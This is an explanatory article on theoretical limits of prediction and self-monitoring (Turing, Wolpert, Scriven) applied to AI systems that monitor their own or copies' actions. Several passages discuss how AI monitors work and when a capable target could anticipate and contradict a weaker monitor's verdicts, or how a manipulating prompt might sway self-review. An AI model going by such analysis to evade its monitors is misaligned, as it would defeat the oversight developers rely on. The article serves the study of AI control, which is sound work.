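# Limits on AI systems predicting or monitoring themselves and copies of themselves

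## What it means to predict or monitor a system, and the diagonal argument

Several results in logic, computer science and philosophy limit what a system can predict about the world it belongs to, and especially about itself. The best known date from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and other logicians proved that no single computer program can answer certain questions about all computer programs. In the 1960s, philosophers found a related paradox in forecasts of human choices. David Wolpert later proved limits on what he calls inference devices, a mathematical model of anything that observes, predicts or remembers. These results had little to do with engineering until companies began using AI models to check the work of AI models.

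Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that builds a coding agent called Claude Code. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. People still review some changes, but according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo. AI systems also check other AI systems well beyond coding. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that one frontier AI agent typically monitors another. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents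 that developers run in-house.

Nobody claims that these checks catch everything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from many laboratories, recommends reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, but concedes that this method, like every other known one, misses some misbehaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Some of the gaps surely exist because the technology is new, but the theoretical results raise the possibility that others would remain however good it became.

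### Three tasks and three arrangements

Checking a system can mean several tasks, which differ greatly in difficulty. A predictor states what the system being checked, called the target, will do before the target does it. A monitor judges whether an action is acceptable once the target has proposed or taken it. The monitor need not have predicted the action, just as a chess arbiter who cannot predict a grandmaster's next move can still tell whether it is legal. The hardest task is to prove, before the target runs, that it will never take a bad action on any input.

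Most of the monitoring in use today consists of judging actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the core approach as blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm, commonly with a language model that reads the actions, the chain of thought or both. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped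 and asked the user. The reviewing agent did not have to forecast any of the 720 actions it judged, and its record on them proves nothing about the next action.

It also matters how the checker is related to its target. A system can check itself, as when Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse immediately after replying, while the whole exchange is still in its context (the text a model can draw on when it produces output). O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, relays the company's report that this has caught misuse that purpose-built classifiers missed. O'Shei worries that a prompt clever enough to get the model to cooperate may still be influencing it when it reviews what it has just done.

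A copy, meaning a second instance of the same model, can do the checking instead. The Claude Code team works this way. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists some of the steps, all carried out by instances of Claude: a subagent reviews each change in a fresh context, other agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding.

In the remaining arrangement, a weaker system monitors a stronger one. This is unavoidable whenever a developer's newest model is more capable than every system available to monitor it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that giving a weak monitor more computing time improved its monitoring of a strong agent, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought.

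Copies of a language model share the same weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, but they may receive different input. An instance's input is all the text it has received, including instructions, conversation, files and the results of earlier steps. Its output usually also depends on chance, because the software draws each next word at random from a weighted list. Two copies with the same input and the same random draws will in principle produce the same text. If their inputs differ, their outputs can be very different. Code review with a copy depends on this, since one instance receives a request to write a function and the other receives the finished function and a request to find faults in it.

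A copy is therefore a ready-made predictor of its target only if it also has the target's input. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems that arise for agents inside the world they act on, discusses two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. A copy in a fresh context shares only the code. Even a copy that receives the target's entire history has a different input, because it is also instructed to forecast or review the target.

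### Determined, but not predictable from inside

The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic description of perfect prediction in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. The idea assumes determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards.

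Laplace did not expect people to reach such knowledge. He wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it, but he saw a small example of it in astronomy. Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace considered the return a triumph of method, and thought that the path of a single molecule of air was just as regular as a comet's, only less well known.

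The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected for embedded predictors, which belong to the same world as their target, so determinism doesn't guarantee that a good enough embedded predictor could foresee everything. Parts of a world without determinism could be highly predictable, and an embedded predictor in a deterministic world faces problems that Laplace's demon does not.

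Prediction is limited partly by resources. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Many systems are also chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting data grows until the forecast is useless. One could hope to avoid both obstacles by forecasting something more limited, such as one small system's next move, and giving the predictor unlimited computing power and data.

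Even with extra power, an embedded predictor faces another obstacle, because its forecast is an event in the world and can affect the target's behaviour. Once somebody writes the forecast down or a machine stores it in memory, it can influence what happens next. The demon does not face this obstacle, since it observes from outside and its conclusions have no effect on anything. Clairaut did not face it either, because the comet's path did not depend on his forecast.

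### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone claims that P is a perfect predictor of computer programs. Given the text of any program that outputs a single digit, 0 or 1, P forecasts that digit. We can test the claim with a program D that runs P on D's own text and then outputs the opposite of the forecast, 1 if P forecasts 0 and 0 if P forecasts 1.

| P's forecast for D | What D outputs | Is the forecast right? |
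|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

So P is wrong about D, and P is not a perfect predictor. This argument doesn't depend on how P works. P could be a simple rule or a vast simulation, and it could have every detail of D, including the fact that D will contradict its prediction. P still has to return one of the two digits, and D will output the other.

Programs like D are called contrarian devices. D needs its own text in order to pass it to P, and programmers have a standard technique, called quining, for writing programs that can reproduce their own text. Another predictor can still predict D correctly. If P's forecast for D is 0, then D outputs 1, so a second predictor that returned 1 for every program would be right about D. That second predictor would fail on a different program, D′, built around it in the same way. The argument shows that every predictor fails on some program,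 but it does not produce a single program that every predictor fails on.

Suppose P forecasts D in the obvious way, by running D and observing its output. D begins by running P on D, which runs D again, and so on without end. P therefore fails by never returning a digit for D, rather than by returning a wrong one.

The name "diagonal" comes from Georg Cantor, who used the device in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are larger than others. Given a list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, written one under another, we can make a new sequence by taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second and so on down the diagonal, and swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. The new sequence differs from the *n*th sequence in its *n*th digit, so it appears nowhere on the list. D applies the same method to programs by doing the opposite whenever P makes a prediction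 about it.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a procedure H always decides this correctly. We can then write a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and uses H to determine whether *p* would halt when given its own text as input. *q* loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no.

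Now suppose *q* is run on its own text. It loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists. This is the same argument as the one about P and D, with "halts" and "runs forever" in place of 1 and 0. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the proof "formalizes an old argument about why you can never have perfect introspection", because anyone who had it could find out what they were going to do in ten seconds and then do something else.

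Textbooks are only roughly right to credit the proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu show that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He first proved that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine will keep printing digits forever. He knew he could prove this by changing the digits along a diagonal, but he feared that readers would suspect a trick, so his proof copies the digits unchanged. Given such a procedure, one could build a machine that goes through all the machines that print forever and copies the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second and so on. Eventually it reaches itself on the list, where its instructions amount to "print whatever digit you print here", and it gets stuck, although it was supposed to print forever. Turing used this result to prove that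 no procedure can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis coined the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the problem about printing a symbol is essentially the same as the halting problem.

Turing's version about printing is the closest to AI safety. If printing the symbol stands for a forbidden act, such as deleting a company's records, then no procedure can correctly determine, for all programs, whether a program will ever commit that act. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

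The theorem still allows us to determine whether many particular programs halt. We can show that a program halts by running it until it stops, and if a program returns to an earlier state, we know it is in a repeating loop and will never halt. Hamkins and Nenu note that the difficulty lies with programs that never stop and never repeat themselves, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist.

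### What the argument depends on

D defeats P only because of certain assumptions in the set-up, and most disputes over what the argument means for real systems are about whether those assumptions hold.

First, the target has to be able to obtain the forecast. D got it by running P. A person might hear it announced or work it out independently. A language model that forecasts its own next answer will normally have the forecast in its context when it answers. If a copy makes the forecast, the developer can withhold it from the target, although a target that knew the copy's input could in principle reproduce the copy's reasoning. A strong target may be able to work out what a weaker predictor will conclude, even though the predictor can't do the same for the target.

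The argument also requires that the target be able to react to the forecast by contradicting it. If D ignored the forecast, P could be right about it, and if D output whatever digit P returned, P could not be wrong. Logic alone cannot settle whether real agents ever behave like contrarian devices, or could come to do so under pressure.

Finally, the argument applies only if P always gives a definite forecast. D can do the opposite of "1", but it is much less clear what the opposite of "1, with probability 70%" would be, and no single output refutes such a forecast. A predictor that may abstain also avoids the contradiction. It can decline to answer about D and be right about every program whose output it does predict, but it then no longer covers every program.

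Judging a proposed action fits these conditions least well. The target has already proposed the action when the monitor judges it, so the target cannot make the verdict false by doing something else. Codex responded to some of its seven denials by trying another route, but a new action that crosses the sandbox's boundary also goes to the reviewing agent.

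## The view that no device can infer everything about the world it is part of

The program D in the last section defeats a predictor by running it and then doing the opposite of its forecast. David Wolpert reached a similar limit without using programs. Wolpert (2000), in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proved that no computer inside the universe can be sure of correctly forecasting every system outside itself before the event, even if it is infinitely fast or has the correct forecast among its inputs. He drew the same conclusion about observation, memory and control. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) recast these limits as a theory of inference devices, based on the mathematical structure that prediction, observation, memory and control share. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the plainest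 version and also covers devices that are right only with some probability.

### Inference devices

Wolpert starts from a set U of possible histories. Each history u describes everything that happens in the universe from beginning to end and obeys the laws of physics, whatever those are. Any fact that varies from one history to another is a function on U. In one example, Γ gives the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon, so Γ(u) is "cloudy" for some histories and "clear" for the rest.

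A device that forecasts the sky is also part of the universe, so the history fixes what the device does too. Wolpert describes the device with two functions. The question function X gives the device's settings in history u, including the question it has to answer, and the answer function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. (Wolpert calls these the setup function and the conclusion function.) The pair (X, Y) is an inference device if it answers yes in at least one history and no in at least one other. The definition does not specify how the device reaches its answer, so the pair could represent an astronomer with a telescope, a weather model or a language model that reads a prompt and replies yes or no.

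A device weakly infers a variable Γ if, for each possible value γ, it has a setting that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ have the value γ?" In symbols, for each γ there must be a setting x such that, in every history where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise. A forecaster that predicts the sky correctly 99% of the time doesn't weakly infer it, because weak inference allows no errors.

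### A device cannot infer its own answer

Take a universe with only four possible histories, one for each combination of two questions and two answers.

| History | Question put to the device | Device's answer | Sky at noon | Correct reply to "Is your answer no?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy | No |
| 2 | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear | Yes |
| 3 | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear | No |
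| 4 | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy | Yes |

The device infers the sky, since its answer is correct in all four histories, but it cannot infer its own answer. To do that, it needs one setting that guarantees a correct reply to "Is your answer yes?" and one that guarantees a correct reply to "Is your answer no?" Either setting works for the first question, because the device's reply is correct whether it is yes or no. Neither works for the second, because the correct reply, shown in the last column, is the opposite of the device's answer in every row.

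The general proof takes Γ to be Y itself and γ to be −1. The device would then need a setting x for which Y(u) is 1 exactly when Y(u) is −1. At least one history has that setting, and the condition cannot hold there. So every device fails to infer at least one variable. Wolpert calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem, because it applies to any version of the demon that is inside the universe.

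The unanswerable question does not have to mention the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and the demon gives its answer at 11 o'clock. Let V be the set of all states the universe could be in at 11 in which the demon answers yes, and let V′ be the set of states those will have become by noon. We ask the demon, "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?" If it answers yes, the universe is in V and will be in V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the universe will be outside V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong again. Someone who did not know how V′ was chosen might take this for an ordinary forecasting problem.

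A second demon could infer the variable that the first cannot. But Wolpert points out that the theorem still applies to a collection of demons with an overseer that chooses the right one for each question. The collection as a whole gives one answer to each question, so it is a single device. The theorem applies to a committee of AI monitors that vote on a final verdict for the same reason.

### Two devices cannot infer each other

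Wolpert's second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. He calls two devices distinguishable if their questions can vary independently, meaning that every setting of one occurs with every setting of the other in some history. One device infers another if it infers the other's answer.

To prove this, suppose that two distinguishable devices could infer each other. Device 1 then has a setting that guarantees a correct reply to "Is device 2's answer yes?", so with that setting the two answers always match (Y₁ = Y₂). Device 2 has a setting that guarantees a correct reply to "Is device 1's answer no?", so with that setting the answers always differ (Y₂ = −Y₁). Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both settings. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either 1 or −1.

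Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid of coloured particles, and a similar grid works for any two devices. Each row is a setting of device 1, each column is a setting of device 2, and each cell shows whether the two answers agree. Device 1 infers device 2 if the answers agree in every cell of one row and disagree in every cell of another. Every column crosses both of those rows, so it contains both an agreement and a disagreement. No setting of device 2 therefore makes the answers always agree or always disagree, so device 2 cannot infer device 1.

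Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, gives the example of two scientists, Bob and Alice, who have unlimited computing power. If Bob has to say what Alice is thinking while Alice has to say what Bob is *not* thinking, they can't both be right.

The theorem also holds for copies. In Wolpert's definition, two devices are copies if the same combinations of setting and answer are possible for both, apart from differences in labelling. Suppose a developer gives two copies of a language model separate instructions and lets them exchange messages before each gives a yes-or-no answer. If every instruction to one can be paired with every instruction to the other, the copies are distinguishable, and at most one can be guaranteed to predict the other. Wolpert proves that one copy can still infer the other, using an example universe of five histories in which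 two distinguishable copies have two settings each.

If two copies always receive the same question and always give the same answer, they are not distinguishable, so the second theorem does not apply. The first theorem still does, because a device that can't infer its own answer can't infer a copy's identical answer either. Two devices can infer each other only if their settings are linked but their answers can differ.

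Wolpert shows that three devices can infer one another in a ring, with device 1 inferring device 2, device 2 inferring device 3 and device 3 inferring device 1, even if every two of them are distinguishable. In his example, the questions put to any two devices determine the question put to the third. If all three questions can vary independently, the ring is impossible, by the same argument as for a pair.

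The second theorem is more relevant to monitoring than the first, because the variable that a device fails to infer is another device's answer rather than an artificial one. If a strong target can infer a weaker monitor's verdicts, and their settings are independent, the monitor can't also infer the target's answers. But the proof needs a history in which the target's task is to contradict the monitor. If the target never has that task, the theorem doesn't show that the monitor will make any mistakes.

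### Strong inference

A developer trying to predict a model usually wants to know how it would respond to many different prompts. Wolpert's notion of strong inference covers this. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setting x₂ of device 2 and either question about device 2's answer, device 1 has a setting that guarantees both that device 2 has the setting x₂ and that device 1 answers the question correctly. Wolpert compares strong inference to a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any other computer's programs.

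Strong inference also covers the case in which a copy's prompt contains the target's whole prompt. The copy's setting then fixes the target's, so the two are no longer distinguishable and the second theorem does not apply. But Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether distinguishable or not. If device 2 strongly infers device 1, then for any setting *a* of device 1, device 2 has a setting *b* that puts device 1 in setting *a* and makes the two answers opposite. If device 1 also strongly infers device 2, it has a setting *c* that puts device 2 in setting *b* and makes the two answers equal. In any history with setting *c*, the answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

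It follows that at most one device in a universe can strongly infer all the others. Wolpert jokingly calls this a "monotheism theorem". In his 2007 abstract, he states it more loosely as a limit of one "strong inference device" per universe, but strong inference in one direction is quite ordinary. If each of a device's settings leaves at least three histories open, some possible device strongly infers it.

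A copy can strongly infer its original only if both have infinitely many settings. For each setting of the original, the copy needs two settings, one for the question "Is the original's answer yes?" and one for "Is the original's answer no?" It therefore needs at least twice as many settings as the original, but it has exactly as many. A language model's context has a maximum length, so a copy can't take in every prompt the original could take in along with an instruction about what to do with it. This restriction is mild in practice, since the copy can still take in any prompt that leaves room for the instruction.

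Wolpert counts the same machine at two different times as two devices, which are copies if the machine works the same way at both times. So a machine that could strongly infer every other device would have to be infinite, and according to Marshall it could do this at only one moment.

### Devices that are right most of the time

Real monitors can be wrong, so it matters how much of these theorems still holds when a device only has to be right with high probability. Wolpert adds a probability distribution over the histories and uses it to define a device's accuracy in inferring Γ. For each value γ, the device's score is its probability of answering "Is it γ?" correctly minus its probability of answering wrongly, at the setting where it does best on that question. Its accuracy is the average of these scores over all values of γ. A perfect device has an accuracy of 1, and a device that is right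 half the time on each question has an accuracy of 0.

Adding probabilities makes the second theorem much weaker. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1, and remarks that the theorem has become "barely true". In his example, one device must still fail on some combinations of settings, but those combinations almost never occur.

A substantial limit returns if the two devices' settings are statistically independent. Wolpert proves the following for devices with two settings each. If every setting has probability 1/2, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the accuracies with which the devices infer each other, then

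ε₁ × ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

For example, each device might have one setting for matching the other's answer and one for contradicting it. Half of the time, one device has to match while the other has to contradict, so exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 50%. If the two rates are equal, each device is right at most 75% of the time. That is an accuracy of 1/2 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 1, so the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. If one device is perfect, the other does no better than chance.

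The figure of 1/4 depends on the settings being equally likely. If the more common settings of devices 1 and 2 have probabilities *p* and *q*, Wolpert's general bound is *p* × *q*. When each device has one of its settings 90% of the time, the bound is 0.81, which allows both devices an accuracy of 0.9. So two AI systems that rarely have to contradict each other could predict each other well, and the bound is restrictive only if such conflicts are common.

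Ananthaswamy (2015), in *Inferring the Limits on Reality*, describes Wolpert's hope that the bound might help explain Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the momentum of a particle. The bound resembles the principle in that both limit a product. But Wolpert acknowledges that his framework has no measure of distance or time, so it cannot yet express anything like Heisenberg's principle.

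Wolpert also shows that if device 1 strongly infers device 2, and device 2 infers some variable perfectly, then device 1 infers that variable perfectly too. This guarantee does not extend to cases where device 2 is only almost perfect. In one example, device 2's accuracy is as close to 1 as one likes, but device 1's is 0, because the settings that let device 1 emulate device 2 occur in exactly the rare histories in which device 2 performs badly.

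### Why the theorems need so few assumptions

The proofs use only the fact that the device's question, its answer and the variable are all functions of the same history. They do not require chaos, quantum mechanics or a finite speed of light, and they hold even in a universe with finitely many histories. The definition of a device sets no limit on computing power, so the theorems would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem.

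The limits do not depend on when the device answers either. According to Marshall, Wolpert presents his results as extending Donald MacKay's argument about predicting a person's future, and says that the same limits apply to memories of the past. A device can fail to infer a variable even if it answers after the event and its input already contains the correct value. In the four-history universe, for instance, no extra information could help the device answer "Is your answer no?" correctly, because either answer would be false.

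Wolpert's theorems hold in deterministic universes too, so the physicist Philippe Binder went too far when he wrote in *Nature* that the results "slam the door" on scientific determinism (quoted by Ananthaswamy).

Wolpert also says the results do not depend on self-reference. Unlike the program D, which had to obtain its own text and pass it to the predictor, an inference device does not need a description of itself or a way to produce one. In the 2000 paper, Wolpert avoids the issue by considering a universe with two computers, each of which has to deal with the other rather than with itself. The argument then applies to any computer unless it is so powerful that its existence rules out an equally powerful one elsewhere.

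The first theorem is still self-referential in one way, since the variable that defeats the device is the device's own answer. Wolpert describes many of his proofs as versions of the liar paradox, in which a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars. His claim is still correct for engineering purposes, because a designer can't escape the theorem by building a device that is unable to represent itself.

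### Some question must fail, but which one?

Wolpert calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and says they are interesting for what they imply. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes Scott Aaronson, who says that the limits on predicting a universe you belong to "always seemed pretty obvious" to him and doubts that Laplace would have disagreed. But Aaronson grants that writing out every assumption formally is often useful.

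A more serious objection is that the theorem implies very little about any particular question. It shows that for every device there is some variable it can't infer, but that variable may be one nobody cares about. Wolpert also proves that for every variable, some possible device infers it, and he says of the limits that "often they are not relevant", because people usually want a device to infer certain chosen variables rather than all of them. For example, a developer may want to know whether an agent will delete a company's records, and the first theorem does not imply that any monitor must get this wrong.

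Wolpert's positive result also does not mean that a good monitor exists, because weak inference is a very undemanding standard and a device that meets it may be useless. A device meets the standard for the question "Is it cloudy?" if it has a setting that occurs only in histories with a clear sky, and always answers no with that setting. The device needs no information about which question it is answering, and it may be right by accident. The low standard makes the impossibility theorems stronger, since a device that fails it would also fail a stricter one.

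Other work finds limits that affect ordinary variables. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies observers that are physical systems inside a simple, classical, deterministic model world. It finds that many of them face a limit on what they can learn, which it calls an epistemic horizon. For example, an observer that starts with only partial information and whose entire physical state serves as its record can learn at most half of the variables of the object it observes. This limit affects far more than one contrived variable, but it depends on the details of the model, whereas Wolpert's theorems hold in every universe.

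Wolpert also proves a limit on devices that check other devices' answers. He says that device 1 corrects device 2 if device 1 has a setting with which it answers yes exactly when device 2 has answered its own question correctly. For every device 1, there is a device 2 that it does not correct. In the proof, device 2 answers correctly exactly when device 1's verdict is that device 2 is wrong. Device 2's question and answer therefore depend on the verdict, which Wolpert's framework allows because it ignores the order of events. But if an AI monitor gives its verdict only after the target has acted, the target could behave like device 2 only by working out the verdict in advance.

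For a particular safety question, then, we have to ask whether the target's behaviour can depend on the checker's answer. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) shows what this dependence requires in a design for a laboratory experiment. A single photon travels through an interferometer, an optical device with two exits, to one of two detectors. A predictor has to forecast which detector will click before a deadline. The experiment's controller runs the predictor on a full description of the experiment, including the controller itself, and then adjusts the optics to send the photon to the other detector. In the ideal case, any deterministic predictor that meets its deadline will be wrong about the version of the experiment built around it.

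Which detector will click is an ordinary question, but the experiment can force the predictor to answer it wrongly only if the forecast physically reaches the controls during the same run. Wani and colleagues propose "Gödel-safe" architectures, which block any route from the description of the experiment, through the predictor, to controls that could affect the result of the current run. Engineers can still store the description, audit it or use it to set up later runs. Blocking the route limits what the control system can do. It also stops the experiment from forcing the predictor to be wrong about which detector will click, though the predictor may still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

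## The view that a system told its forecast can always defeat it

The photon experiment can force a predictor to be wrong only if the forecast reaches the controls in time. A person who hears a forecast in time can defeat it without any equipment. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács gives the example of a friend who announces that you will order paella. You can prove the friend wrong by ordering something else. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this ability makes human behaviour unpredictable in principle, even if the laws of nature fix every choice in advance. Philosophers call the puzzle the paradox of predictability, and they still disagree about what it proves.

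### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot predict its own future. He wanted to refute Laplace's deterministic picture of the world without appealing to quantum mechanics. One of his arguments rests on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent set of rules covering arithmetic leaves some questions unanswerable, including whether the rules are consistent. Suppose we ask a machine today whether it will be able to tell tomorrow that the information it then holds is consistent. Popper argued that the machine cannot predict this, because the question of consistency is undecidable for it. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, who revived the subject in 2010, point out that a machine designed to answer every mathematical question with an error message could easily predict its own answer.

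Another of Popper's arguments has lasted better. As Takács relates it, once a target acquires information about its predictor, the target's behaviour depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor can predict the target only by predicting itself. Popper restated his case in a book, and its reviewer in the London Review of Books (*The Open Universe*) accepts as reasonable the claim that no calculator can predict its own future. Popper went on to conclude that even classical physics is indeterministic, but most later authors conclude only that a deterministic world need not be predictable by a predictor inside it.

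Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, assumed for the sake of argument that the brain works as mechanically as a clock. Suppose scientists record the state of Peter's brain without disturbing it and calculate that he will choose porridge over prunes. If they don't tell him, they will be right. But a belief is itself a state of the brain, so if they tell Peter and he believes them, his brain is no longer in the state they used for the calculation. Even if they found a forecast that allowed for the effect of telling him, it would be correct if he believed it but might not be if he didn't, so he would not be mistaken to reject it. From 1960 onwards MacKay argued that people are not obliged to accept any forecast of their own choice until they have decided. He made an exception for sneezing and blinking, which he thought a scientist could in principle predict correctly even if the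 person was told.

By MacKay's argument, a forecast is no longer guaranteed to be true once the person it describes hears it, but it can still be true. For example, someone who loves porridge will probably still eat it after hearing a forecast that they will. Takács adapts the argument to a person who reads a forecast of his own decision on a monitor, but concludes too quickly that because the person's brain has changed, his decision will change too.

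Scriven closed this gap by imagining a target whose strongest wish is to avoid correct prediction. Lewis and Richardson set out his argument in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. The target learns the forecast, either from the predictor or by repeating the predictor's calculation on the same data, and then does something else. Reversing the forecast doesn't help the predictor, because however many times it does so, the target reproduces the final forecast and violates it.

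### The race to finish the calculation

In a 1966 reply to Scriven, Lewis and Richardson point out that his argument requires the best possible predictor, since the failure of a poor one proves nothing about what is predictable in principle. The predictor must therefore know all the relevant facts and laws, make no errors and have enough computing power to finish its calculation. The target must know as much, make no errors and have enough computing power to repeat that calculation. Scriven stated only the target's requirements and did not consider that the two sets might conflict.

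They can conflict because how much each side needs to calculate depends on how much the other does. The predictor has to work out what the target will do, including the target's attempt to repeat the predictor's work, and the target has to repeat all of that. Suppose each side needs one more step than the other can carry out. Then no pair of step limits lets both sides finish. A predictor with 1,001 steps can predict a target with 1,000, but a target with 1,002 can repeat that predictor's work.

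Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the target can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they take the strangeness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. If the premise is false and the predictor finishes, the target does not learn the forecast in time, and the forecast is right. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess, but a predictor with more computing power could have succeeded.

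They also explain why the assumption is easy to miss. For any given target, some predictor could do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some target could. Both statements are true, but people can easily merge them into "both can do enough", which sounds as if the same predictor and target could both do enough against each other. Without the assumption, Scriven's argument shows only that every predictor has some target it cannot predict. He wanted to show that a single target defeats every predictor, and the program D is not such a target either.

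Scriven could instead suppose that the target has no limit and can wait to choose until it has copied the forecast. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be unlimited too. If either side finished, the other eventually would as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both sides must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

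Their reply is strong if the target has to work out the forecast for itself, but much weaker if the target is told the forecast, because doing the opposite then takes hardly any computing power.

### Forecasts from inside and outside

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a simple contrarian device, a box with a red light and a green light. If somebody feeds it the forecast "green", it flashes red, and if they feed it "red", it flashes green. Determinism doesn't prevent anyone from building this device, because the box only turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs. Even a predictor with unlimited time and computing power will be wrong if it has to feed its forecast to the box.

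Rummens and Cuypers explain the failure by distinguishing embedded predictors from external ones. According to Takács, they hold that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the target's universe and the target learns the forecast and then does the opposite.

We can put their explanation in symbols. Write 0 for red and 1 for green, and let P be the embedded predictor's forecast and A the light that the box flashes. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both P and A. An external observer, such as Laplace's demon, makes a separate forecast P\*, which is not an event in that universe, so the observer can always set P\* equal to A. The embedded predictor has no separate quantity to adjust, and it succeeds only if P = A. But the box is wired so that A = 1 − P. Success would therefore require P = 1 − P, and the only solution, 1/2, is not a permitted forecast.

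Suppose the predictor's rule is to answer "red" whenever it can't find a forecast that would come true. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can work out that the box will flash green. The predictor can't give that answer even though it knows it, because the box would then flash red.

An observer inside the universe has the same advantage if the forecast doesn't significantly affect the target before the target acts, as with Clairaut's comet. In one of Takács's examples, somebody mails Jacob a prediction of how he will vote, but Jacob reads it only after voting.

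### Is the problem one of computability?

Victor Gijsbers instead traces the paradox to Turing's result about the halting problem. In Takács's account of the argument, an observer outside the universe has no advantage if it calculates by the same method as the embedded predictor. If the target can also carry out that method, it can obtain the result and do the opposite, as D does, and both predictors will fail. Gijsbers writes that under this condition a predictor "will not, in general, be able to predict" what the system does. Takács goes further and concludes that nobody can ever predict any deterministic system, but that does not follow, because Turing's theorem is consistent with many programs being easy to predict.

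Rummens replied that some clear examples of the paradox involve nothing undecidable. He is right about the box with two lights, because anyone can work out its response to either input in one step. Wolpert's theorems also suggest that computability is not essential, since they would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem. Gijsbers's explanation fits better when nobody tells the target its forecast and it has to run the predictor to learn it. That calculation may never end, as happens when a predictor runs D to find out what D will do.

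### Why can't the predictor get it right?

Ismael argues that a simple box can guarantee a predictor's failure even in a deterministic universe, because no predictor embedded in that universe can know enough about it. In Newton's physics, even a list of everything that has happened so far does not settle what the box will do, because something missing from the list could still interfere. The predictor would also have to know that the list was complete, and it cannot learn this by adding more items. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so something the predictor could not have detected before making its forecast can still affect the box afterwards.

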